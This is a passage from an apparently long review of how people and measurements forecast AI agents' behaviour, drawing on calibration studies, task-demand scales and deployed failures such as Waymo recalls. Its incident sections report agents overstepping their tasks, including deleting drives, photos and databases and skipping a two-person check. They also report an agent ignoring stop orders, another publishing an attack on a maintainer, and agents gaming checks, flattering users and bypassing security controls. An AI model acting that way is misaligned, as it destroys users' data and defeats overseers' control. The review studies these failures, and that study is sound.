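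*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of newer models, used other AI models as the predictors. It tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, some of them medical records that differed in one or two details. The explanations reduced the predictors' errors by 11 to 37 percent. A rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, for example, would reduce errors by a third. A model's explanations of its own answers helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones.

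But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would avoid taking action when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Explanations may also be least useful for the behavior that worries overseers most. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied how two of Alibaba's Qwen models explained their mistakes and other unusual behavior. The models' ordinary explanations did not help AI predictors. After the models were trained to give better explanations, their explanations became more specific and confident but were often wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which may have done better without them.

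### Predicting traits and actions

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) examined people's predictions of a chatbot's character rather than its next answer. The researchers asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before talking to it, each participant rated how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers compared these ratings with scores calculated from the internal activity of the underlying model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it processed the instructions.

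On average, participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. But their ratings rose and fell with the scores for every trait, so they had a reasonable idea of which instructions would produce more empathy. The gaps may be partly due to differences between the rating scale and the model's scores, which the researchers had to rescale. The scores were also predictions of the chatbot's behavior, not measurements of it.

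Half of the experiment tested whether seeing these scores helped. People who saw them rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.6 out of 7 afterward, compared with 5.1 for the others, but were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior. The effect on trust is uncertain, because the change in trust during the experiment did not differ significantly between the two groups.

People also have expectations about how AI systems will reason. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played a game in which everyone picks a number and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, everyone picks zero. Participants chose zero more often against language models than against people. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six pointed to the models' reasoning ability and four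 expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. This resembles the intentional stance, because these players worked out what a rational or cooperative opponent would do. The results do not show whether the players were right about the models.

Predicting a series of actions is closer to an overseer's job. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched three runs by an agent that moved around a grid according to a fixed script. They then saw the start of a new run and predicted what the agent would do next. The same procedure could work with an AI agent instead of a scripted one, though its behavior would be much less regular.

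### The missing comparison

These studies show that people predict AI performance from how hard a task is for humans, and that this can mislead them. But school mathematics and diagrams do not require a model to keep track of hidden objects or false beliefs, and none of the studies changed an AI system's intuitive physics or psychology and then measured how well people could predict its behavior. They therefore cannot show whether a gap in either makes a system harder to predict than some other weakness would.

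An experiment could test this with two simulated kitchen robots that succeed equally often. Each would fetch items that are either in plain view or in a drawer where the robot has just seen someone put them. Half of the items would be dry and half wet. Both robots could run on the same model. One would lose track of hidden objects because its harness deletes its record of anything out of view. The other would have a weak grip, so the simulator would make it drop some of the wet items.

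The table gives made-up success rates for the robots, along with the forecasts of someone who expects tasks that are hard for people to be hard for the robots too.

| Item | Forecast for either robot | Robot that loses track of hidden objects | Robot with a weak grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, in view | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Slippery, in view | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Dry, in the drawer | 90% | 50% | 90% |
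| Slippery, in the drawer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both robots succeed 70 percent of the time, and chance contributes 0.17 to the Brier score for each. The forecasts for the robot with a weak grip are exactly right, so its score stays at 0.17. The forecasts for the other robot are off by 40 percentage points for half of the items, which adds 0.08 and brings the score to 0.25.

If the comparison robot instead failed at random on 30 percent of all items, someone who forecast a 70 percent chance of success every time would get a Brier score of 0.21 for both robots. The experiment would then not show the effect of the first robot's strange pattern.

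Forecasters should also predict what the robot will do if it fails, since a robot that asks for help causes less trouble than one that tips over a pot. Half of them could receive a one-sentence warning about each robot's weakness before they start. If the warning closed the gap between the two scores, overseers would need good documentation more than robots that share human expectations.

A version of the experiment for intuitive psychology could use two robots that pass on messages about where things are. One would garble long messages. The other would assume that everybody knows whenever something is moved, so a short message to Anna might leave out that her keys were moved while she was in the garden. Forecasters would probably expect the first kind of error but not the second.

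## Forecasting agents from measurements instead of intuition

A robot that assumes everybody knows about every move would surprise its overseer, but anyone who studied its record could find the pattern without knowing what people expect of robots. Overseers might therefore do better to rely on measurements instead of intuition. These measurements include the agent's own statements of confidence and its results on tasks that someone has already analyzed.

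### Agents' confidence in their own work

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, safety and predictability. Robustness is whether the agent copes when a tool fails, a date format changes or a user rewords a request. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results. They measure predictability by comparing the agent's confidence with its success.

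The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 research tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, where they change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

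The researchers scored these ratings with the Brier score and two narrower measures. Calibration is how closely the agent's average confidence matches its actual success rate among tasks where it was about equally confident. Discrimination is how often the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always states 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help an overseer decide which tasks to check.

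The models' accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse for some of the latest models. It generally improved on the airline tasks, but from a low level. For most models, an overseer who threw out the lowest-confidence airline work would have done no better than one who threw out work at random.

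The agent also gives these ratings too late to prevent harm, after it has issued the refund. The ratings may be least useful when the agent lacks a prior. A robot that doesn't expect hidden objects to persist could be fully confident that the kitchen has no ladle.

### Forecasts from the demands of a task

An overseer could instead compare what a task requires with what a model can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed 18 scales for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The scales cover areas of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual a task is. Each has a written guide for rating demand from level 0 (none) to level 5 and above. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A false-belief story like the one about Anna's keys might get a 4 for modeling other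 minds and a 0 for working with numbers.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. A model with an ability of 2 in logic will probably fail a question that demands level 4, even if its subject knowledge is strong. To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a statistical tool on each model's past results. Its only inputs are the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

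They tested this on 15 models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate. The averages in the table give more weight to more accurate models. "New tasks" means the tool had seen no questions from that task, and "new benchmarks" means it had seen none from the whole benchmark.

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
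| Calibration error (0 is perfect) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The forecasts lose some accuracy on unfamiliar material but remain useful. A language model trained to forecast from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Ratings that people can understand seem to carry over better than the patterns that model found in the text. However, discrimination on new benchmarks fell most for models that reason before answering, by 0.05 to 0.11. The researchers think one cause is that their collection has too few questions hard enough to make these models fail.

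Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a company article about the method, reports that its predictions are about 88 percent accurate for models such as GPT-4o and that they work on unfamiliar tasks. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is the discrimination score for predictions about GPT-4o on familiar tasks. That score measures how well the predictions separate successes from failures, not how often they are correct. Always predicting success would have been correct for GPT-4o 71 percent of the time, without separating its successes from its failures at all.

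The questions barely test two of the three common-sense scales, the one for spatial relationships and physical interactions and the one for other people's beliefs and intentions. The third scale covers everyday knowledge. *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists 63 text-based tasks. None is devoted to everyday physics, and the only one labeled as spatial has 34 questions. About 300 questions involve modeling other minds, mostly at low levels. Few tasks resemble an agent's work. The good forecasts therefore do not show that the method can predict failures caused by missing priors.

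It could probably be extended to do so. A scale for hidden objects might put a ladle on the counter at level 0, one in a closed drawer at level 2, and one in a pot that someone has carried out to the garden at level 4. If a robot tested at level 2, its overseer would know not to send it for the ladle in the garden, even if that looks easy.

### Forecasts for agents

An agent's success also depends on its harness. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) forecasts coding agents' success by adding separate ability scores for the model and the harness. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the sum of the two scores minus the task's difficulty. With a model score of 1.5, a harness score of 0.5 and a difficulty of 1, z is 1 and the chance is 73 percent. With a harness score of 0, it would be 62 percent.

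This lets a company forecast how an untested combination of model and harness will perform, provided each part has a record. But the formula assumes that a harness raises z by the same amount on every task and for every model. That assumption fails in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a handcrafted harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 enormously in one game and not at all in another. Ge and colleagues also estimated difficulty partly from each task's official solution and tests, which an overseer usually doesn't have when giving an agent a new job.

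In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) forecast a task's difficulty from its description and setting, using results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in coding, web browsing and other fields. They also found a problem with the discrimination score that Ge and colleagues used. A tool that gave every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. A tool that knew only the average difficulty of each benchmark scored 0.806. Neither could distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark. Ge and colleagues' forecasts did beat a baseline that knew each agent's average success rate, so they contain some information about the tasks.

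This objection applies less to the tool built by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, because it forecasts one model at a time. Part of its score may still come from distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones.

Krsteski and Meyer therefore checked whether their forecasts put the tasks within each benchmark in the right order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relationship, was 0.40 for familiar benchmarks and 0.23 for new ones. If difficulty roughly follows a bell curve, someone using the forecasts would correctly pick the harder of two tasks about 64 percent of the time on familiar benchmarks and 58 percent on new ones. Forecasts this accurate could help someone design a benchmark, but they are a poor basis for letting an agent work unsupervised.

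The forecasts' errors may be more useful to an overseer. Krsteski and Meyer look into tasks that turn out much harder than forecast, because some are impossible or have faulty grading. If a task is sound and one agent keeps failing it, the agent may have a gap that nobody suspected.

### Forecasting what a model tends to do

Forecasting whether an agent will succeed does not show how it will behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need (2026)* extends the work on ability scales to propensities, or what a model tends to do. Propensities can shift unexpectedly when a company trains a model further, which matters to an overseer who is used to the previous version.

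In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They trained three models on 50 example answers that showed one trait, then had another AI model grade how much the other traits had changed. The table shows how well different forecasts matched these side effects.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the result |
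|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgment, with its best instructions | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B's forecast about itself | 0.23 |

Knowledge of human personality helped somewhat in forecasting a model's behavior, but measurements of another model helped much more. Forecasts based on human psychology sometimes got even the direction of a change wrong. For example, training for cooperation made models less agreeable and less caring toward users, and more willing to comply with harmful requests. An overseer who thought of the retrained model as a more cooperative person would have expected the opposite.

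The best forecast requires training other models in the same way. It also depends on the type of training, because the side effects were different when Hunter and colleagues rewarded a model for showing a trait instead of giving it examples. Giving the model an instruction and testing it again takes much less effort, and it worked fairly well. But the researchers ran each experiment only once and graded short written answers, not actions, so forecasts of an agent's behavior could be less accurate than these figures.

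### Random and systematic errors

All these methods look for patterns in failures, so they work only to the extent that such patterns exist. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. It splits error into squared bias, which comes from the model's average behavior, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. Its main measure is variance as a share of total error.

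If a hospital robot gets through a doorway with probability *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to the failure rate, 1 − *p*. The robot that always stalls at metal strips has a *p* of 0 at doorways with strips and 1 everywhere else, so none of its error is random. The robot with the loose sensor has a *p* of 0.9 at every doorway. Its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so 90 percent of its error is random.

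Hägele and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models attempt science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. A larger share of the models' error was random when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random.

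*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the extra randomness in this comparison may come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The objection is reasonable, but it matters more for explaining the errors than for forecasting them. Either way, an overseer who sees an unusually long run has some reason to expect a less regular mistake.

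The effect of model size is less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more systematic errors on easy questions, while on the hardest questions the random share of errors stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy. The largest of these models is small by the standards of late 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models and found that larger ones were often less consistent, perhaps because they have more ways to do a task.

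The random share of a model's error can rise even as its random error falls. Suppose an upgrade cuts a model's squared bias from 0.20 to 0.04 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.06. The random share rises from 33 to 60 percent, although both kinds of error have shrunk. Critics attacked the researchers for calling this share "incoherence". One of the researchers agreed in the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

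### One agent in one new situation

Suppose two kitchen robots each fail 20 tasks out of 100. The first fails the 20 tasks that involve an item in a closed drawer, and the second fails at random. An overseer who knows this and has time to check 20 tasks can catch all of the first robot's failures but only about four of the second's.

By contrast, retrying helps the second robot, which fails twice in a row only 4 percent of the time, but not the first, which fails at the drawer every time. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that averaging a model's answers over many attempts reduces random error but not systematic error. However, they point out that an agent often cannot undo its actions. A robot that spills soup, for example, cannot put it back in the pot.

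The second robot's overseer therefore knows only the robot's chance of failing a given task. A 20 percent chance of failure is enough to decide whether to let the robot carry hot soup, but not to predict whether it will drop a particular bowl. Giving the robot better priors wouldn't help, because its failures have nothing to do with what it expects of objects.

The first robot illustrates the main argument's weak point. Its missing prior surprises an overseer who relies on intuition, but one with a record of its failures can forecast its behavior perfectly in that kitchen. The argument is therefore strongest when no relevant record exists, such as with a new agent, after an update or in an unfamiliar place. Forecasts based on task demands also became less accurate on new benchmarks, and Bellot and colleagues' limits support the same conclusion.

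Suppose the first robot moves to a kitchen where the ladle hangs behind a curtain. Its record of failures at drawers is not enough to predict whether it will fail here too. If it fails at drawers because it loses track of anything out of sight, it will also fail at the curtain, but if it fails because it can't recognize the drawer handles on camera, it will probably succeed. Before the robot starts work, the overseer could learn which forecast to make by running a controlled test of whether the robot expects hidden objects to persist.

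## What deployed vehicles, robots and software agents have done

Many agents are deployed without a controlled test of this kind, so people discover gaps in what the agents expect only during use, if at all. Regulators, companies and users have recorded many failures of deployed systems. These records are relevant to the argument about missing priors if they show whether the behavior surprised the people responsible, what caused it, whether anyone could have foreseen the next case, and how often it happens. The cause is usually the hardest to establish, because a perception error, a vague instruction, a habit from training or a careless setup can all look like a lack of common sense.

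### Robotaxis at school buses

Some of the most detailed records are about Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. When Waymo recalls its cars, it files a description of the defect with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US auto safety regulator. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update.

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the system sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

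This is the clearest field case in which a machine's intuitive psychology contributed to a failure. A person who sees the flashing lights knows that the bus driver means to stay put while children get on or off. The car's software also predicted what others intended, but it predicted wrongly. For the failure to occur, the software also had to rank getting out of the way above staying stopped. Waymo says that its fix changed this priority, so the cars may still misjudge what a school bus is about to do without acting on that error.

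The behavior seems to have surprised Waymo. The feature had been in the cars before August without causing this problem, so experience with the older software would have been misleading. The first known case came on September 22, soon after most cars got the new release. Engineers identified the behavior in October because the cars were passing stopped buses more often. NHTSA began its own investigation on October 17, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason.

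Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions. If all 3,067 recalled cars had been on the road every day, that would be about one citation per 13,000 days of driving by one car. But police do not cite every violation, and it would be more useful to know what share of the stopped school buses they met the cars passed.

Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, but the violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter about a car that passed a bus in Austin, Texas, while a student was still in the road. The letter said the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

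NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a case with a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

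By November 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Someone could have predicted more incidents by counting past ones, but Waymo's explanation would have led them to expect the incidents to stop, because it covered only one of the ways a car could end up passing a bus.

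### Floods, cones and a hidden child

A robotaxi that drives into a flood seems to lack intuitive physics. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026), but nobody was hurt.

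The car detected the water, so this was not a simple failure of perception. Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads. Water can carry off a car on a slow road too, so the restriction to faster roads suggests that the software put too much weight on the danger of stopping in fast traffic. The car may instead have misjudged the depth, or its software may not have represented what deep water does to a car. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank.

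On the same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, which it could do without knowing the cause of the accident. This is a practical use of a validity envelope, but nobody had set the limit correctly before the accident. The recall covers software going back to March 2022 and describes only one event, so the cars' earlier record would have given little warning.

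Construction zones were a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

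Drivers keep out of a coned-off lane because they know someone put the cones there to keep them out, even though cones don't physically block a car. A system that accounted only for solid obstacles would find enough room to drive between the cones, so this mistake could come from a gap in social understanding even if the car's physical reasoning were perfect. Waymo's explanation neither confirms nor rules this out. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. The passenger was taking the intentional stance, but attributing panic to the car would not have helped anyone predict that it would drive between cones.

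These failures came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in similar conditions, whereas human drivers' mistakes are more independent of each other. Once one car has entered a closed lane, its overseers have good reason to expect others to do the same.

Waymo had updated every affected car by June 29, but the problem with closed lanes recurred in the fall. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports two more recalls. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) dates Waymo's announcement to November 20. The recalls covered all 4,488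 cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

A driver who sees an officer's raised hand has to infer that the officer wants the car to wait for another signal. These cars had trouble staying stopped, as did the cars at school buses. The two failures could share a cause, such as difficulty estimating how long a person wants the car to wait, or come from unrelated parts of the software.

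On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child, who had minor injuries, had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA (2026) is investigating the collision. This problem differs from losing track of an object already seen, such as a ladle in a drawer, because the car may never have seen the child before then. To slow down in time, it would have had to infer from the school, the hour and the parked cars that a child might be there. Even a careful human driver who made that inference might have hit the child.

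### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Some Waymo cars stopped short of the dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle, and Fortune (2025) describes traffic swerving around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that broken traffic lights should be "a routine problem for self-driving cars".

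*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

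A made-up rate shows why small outages gave so little warning. Suppose a car asks for confirmation at one dark signal in 50. Remote workers get two requests if the fleet meets 100 dark signals in a minor outage, and 140 if it meets 7,000 in a day, many within a few hours. Each car behaves as before, so someone could accurately forecast what one car would do at one intersection and still be wrong to forecast that the fleet would keep moving.

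The failure therefore came from the setup around the cars, much as an AI agent can fail because its harness deletes the model's notes. It also involved the whole fleet, so no test of a single car could have revealed it. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford University, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

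Waymo has since started giving its cars information about regional outages so that they hesitate less. That should help them handle another blackout, but it would help less in a disaster that blocked the roads or cut the cars' connection to remote workers for some other reason.

### What crash rates leave out

By Waymo's figures, the fleet involved in these incidents is much safer than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* repeats the company's figures of 80 percent fewer injury crashes, 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes involving pedestrians. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says the cars have 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes, which is the same as 92 percent fewer.

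A car with a low crash rate can still behave unpredictably. The school bus violations behind the first recall are not included in the crash rate, because none of them led to a collision. But a low crash rate does limit the number of surprising crashes. With a twelfth as many crashes as human drivers, robotaxis would have a sixth as many baffling ones, even if every robotaxi crash baffled investigators and half of human crashes followed familiar patterns, such as drunk driving.

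A system's good record can also make people less prepared for its next failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla driver who died in a 2016 crash while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that required supervision. The driver had used it regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On the last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

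Recall files don't record what other drivers expected, so they cannot show how often people misjudge automated cars. The power failure suggests one way this might happen. People normally expect a car that enters an intersection to leave it, and those behind a stalled robotaxi had to revise that expectation quickly.

### Household robots

Robots that do housework fail far more often than robotaxis. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, found that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks. Most of these tasks are routine for people.

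An overseer who uses the published 12 percent figure as the forecast for every task gets a Brier score of 0.11. Someone who assumes that the robot will manage 80 percent of chores, because people find them easy, gets 0.57. Knowing the published figure would remove most of that error.

The success rate does not show why the robots fail, or whether a robot that can't serve the soup will stand still or tip the pot.

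Home robots may have attracted few incident reports partly because people are unlikely to leave a robot alone in the kitchen if it fails seven times out of eight. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents, mainly involving software, and expect different kinds of harm once physical robots have comparable autonomy. Overseeing robots will be harder when they succeed often enough for people to stop watching.

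### An agent that ran a shop

Anthropic has tested how well its Claude models run a shop in a series of trials called Project Vend. Wang and colleagues describe a trial in which a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into lowering prices and giving away stock. It also set prices to zero, approved unsuitable purchases and bought a live fish, and the business went broke.

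The agent may have given in to requests for discounts because it lacked the intuitive psychology of a human shopkeeper, who expects customers to want low prices and to argue for them. Or it may have understood the customers' motives and given in because its training had rewarded it for being agreeable. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the agent, at each request, what the customer was trying to achieve. If it answered correctly and still cut the price, it had the knowledge, though it might have failed to use it, as models did in *SimpleToM*.

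Another possibility is that models have trouble running any business for long. Margondai and colleagues summarize results from Vending-Bench, a simple simulated business. Every model tested had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. Results varied widely between runs, and the limit on how much text a model can hold at once did not clearly explain the failures.

Each giveaway in the office trial may have looked minor, and the decline became obvious only as they added up. But the direction of the errors was easy to predict after the first few days, because customers always pushed prices down and the agent kept yielding. An overseer could have dealt with this by having the harness reject any price below cost, without finding out what the agent understood about people.

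### Ordinary requests that went too far

Wang and colleagues collected their incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In several incidents, an agent took a request further than a sensible person would have. The table's third column gives an assumption that a human assistant would probably have made.

| Task | What the agent did | What a person would have assumed | What the setup allowed |
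|---|---|---|---|
| Find cheap eggs | OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen for about $31 | Someone who asks for prices has not yet decided to buy | Charging the user's card |
| Tidy a desktop | Claude Cowork removed a folder with about 15 years of family photos | People want to keep their family photos | Removing files without the user seeing which |
| Clear one project's cache | Google's Antigravity deleted an entire drive partition | The user wants to keep everything else | A delete command that bypasses the recycle bin |
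| Explore a gym's booking system | An agent removed another member from a waitlist and could not put them back | The other member wants the place | Changing other people's bookings |
| Fix a bug | Amazon's Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live environment, which put a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours | People are using the service | An engineer's access rights, which let it skip a two-person check |

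All of these assumptions concern what people want, so a weak grasp of intuitive psychology could explain every case in the table, but so could simpler faults. The agent that deleted the partition may have mistyped a path while trying to clear only the cache, and the agent that tidied the desktop may not have opened the folder. The incident reports rarely contain enough detail to show which explanation is right.

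Wang and colleagues put more weight on the last column, arguing that the form a failure took depended less on the model's competence than on how much the agent could do between human checks. If Operator had only been able to report prices, the same misunderstanding would have produced a list of egg prices. The argument convincingly explains the damage, but the incidents cannot show that the setup matters more than the model, because nobody ran the same model on the same task in two setups. Wang and colleagues propose that evaluators run this comparison.

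An overseer can also fail to predict what an agent will do because they don't know what its setup allows. A coding agent in the software tool Cursor was doing a routine job for the company PocketOS when it deleted the company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that the company had for managing web domains, but the token also permitted deletion. An overseer who did not know this could not have predicted the deletion, even with a perfect understanding of the agent's mind.

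Agents also surprise experts. A director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, watched an agent built with the OpenClaw software start deleting emails in bulk. The agent ignored repeated orders to stop, and the director had to get to a computer to end the program. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. People expect someone who hears "stop" to stop, and this expectation is so basic that few would think to test it first.

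Another OpenClaw agent surprised people by acting too much like a person. A volunteer who maintained a software project rejected the agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent looked up the volunteer and published a post accusing them of discrimination. This reaction is familiar in people, but people don't usually expect it from a coding tool. The argument about missing priors assumes that overseers expect agents to be more humanlike than they are, but here people seem to have made the opposite mistake.

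### Which failures users notice

An overseer can learn from a failure only after noticing it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied this in two stages in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They first collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, most of which were about coding or language models. A language model found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected, and sorted the failures into 23 categories. In July and August 2026, 73 experienced agent users read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Each person rated five categories.

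| Failure | Share of failures reported on Reddit | Raters who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounding more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passing a check without doing the real job | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Giving in to the user despite contrary evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Too much flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
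| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Across all 23 categories, how often Reddit users complained about a failure was unrelated to how many raters had experienced it. Unprompted recall was also a poor guide to experience. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of their own, and none mentioned flattery. But almost everyone who rated that category had seen an agent give in to a user against the evidence, which makes agreeableness a more plausible explanation for the vending agent's discounts.

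Users tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. Bypassing a security control had the highest severity rating, 4.2 out of 5. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, by about half a point on the five-point scale. But users can report having experienced a failure only if they noticed it, so this gap would appear even if experience didn't teach them what to look for.

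The survey also contains a rough measure of surprise. In 64 of the 365 ratings, or about one in six, an experienced user called the failure implausible, although at least one other participant in the same small group had experienced that category of failure. Some of these users may have been right about their own agents, since tools and tasks differ.

Few of the complaints seem to stem from missing priors about objects. In 3.2 percent of the failures reported on Reddit, the agent misstated what existed in its surroundings, such as which files were there, and in 0.5 percent it stuck to a plan that events had made outdated. In 13 percent, it ignored an explicit instruction. But Mittal and colleagues deliberately left out cases where an agent lacked the ability to do a task, which could include many failures to keep track of things.

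The mix of complaints also changed over the 18 months. Failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31 to 21 percent of the total, while complaints about wasted time and money and about agents stopping too early made up a growing share. An overseer who had learned in early 2025 to watch for ignored instructions would have been less well prepared for the agents of mid-2026.

In 152 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, nobody caught an error before it affected later steps or other people. For instance, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a security check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones, and more than 170 applications went online with the flaw. In another 60 incidents, people could see the problem but had no chance to stop it. This happened in 22 percent of the incidents in which the agent worked largely by itself, but in only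 1 percent of those in which a person took part at each step. Wang and colleagues warn against reading such figures as rates for deployed systems, because the data include only incidents that someone made public.

### What reports select for

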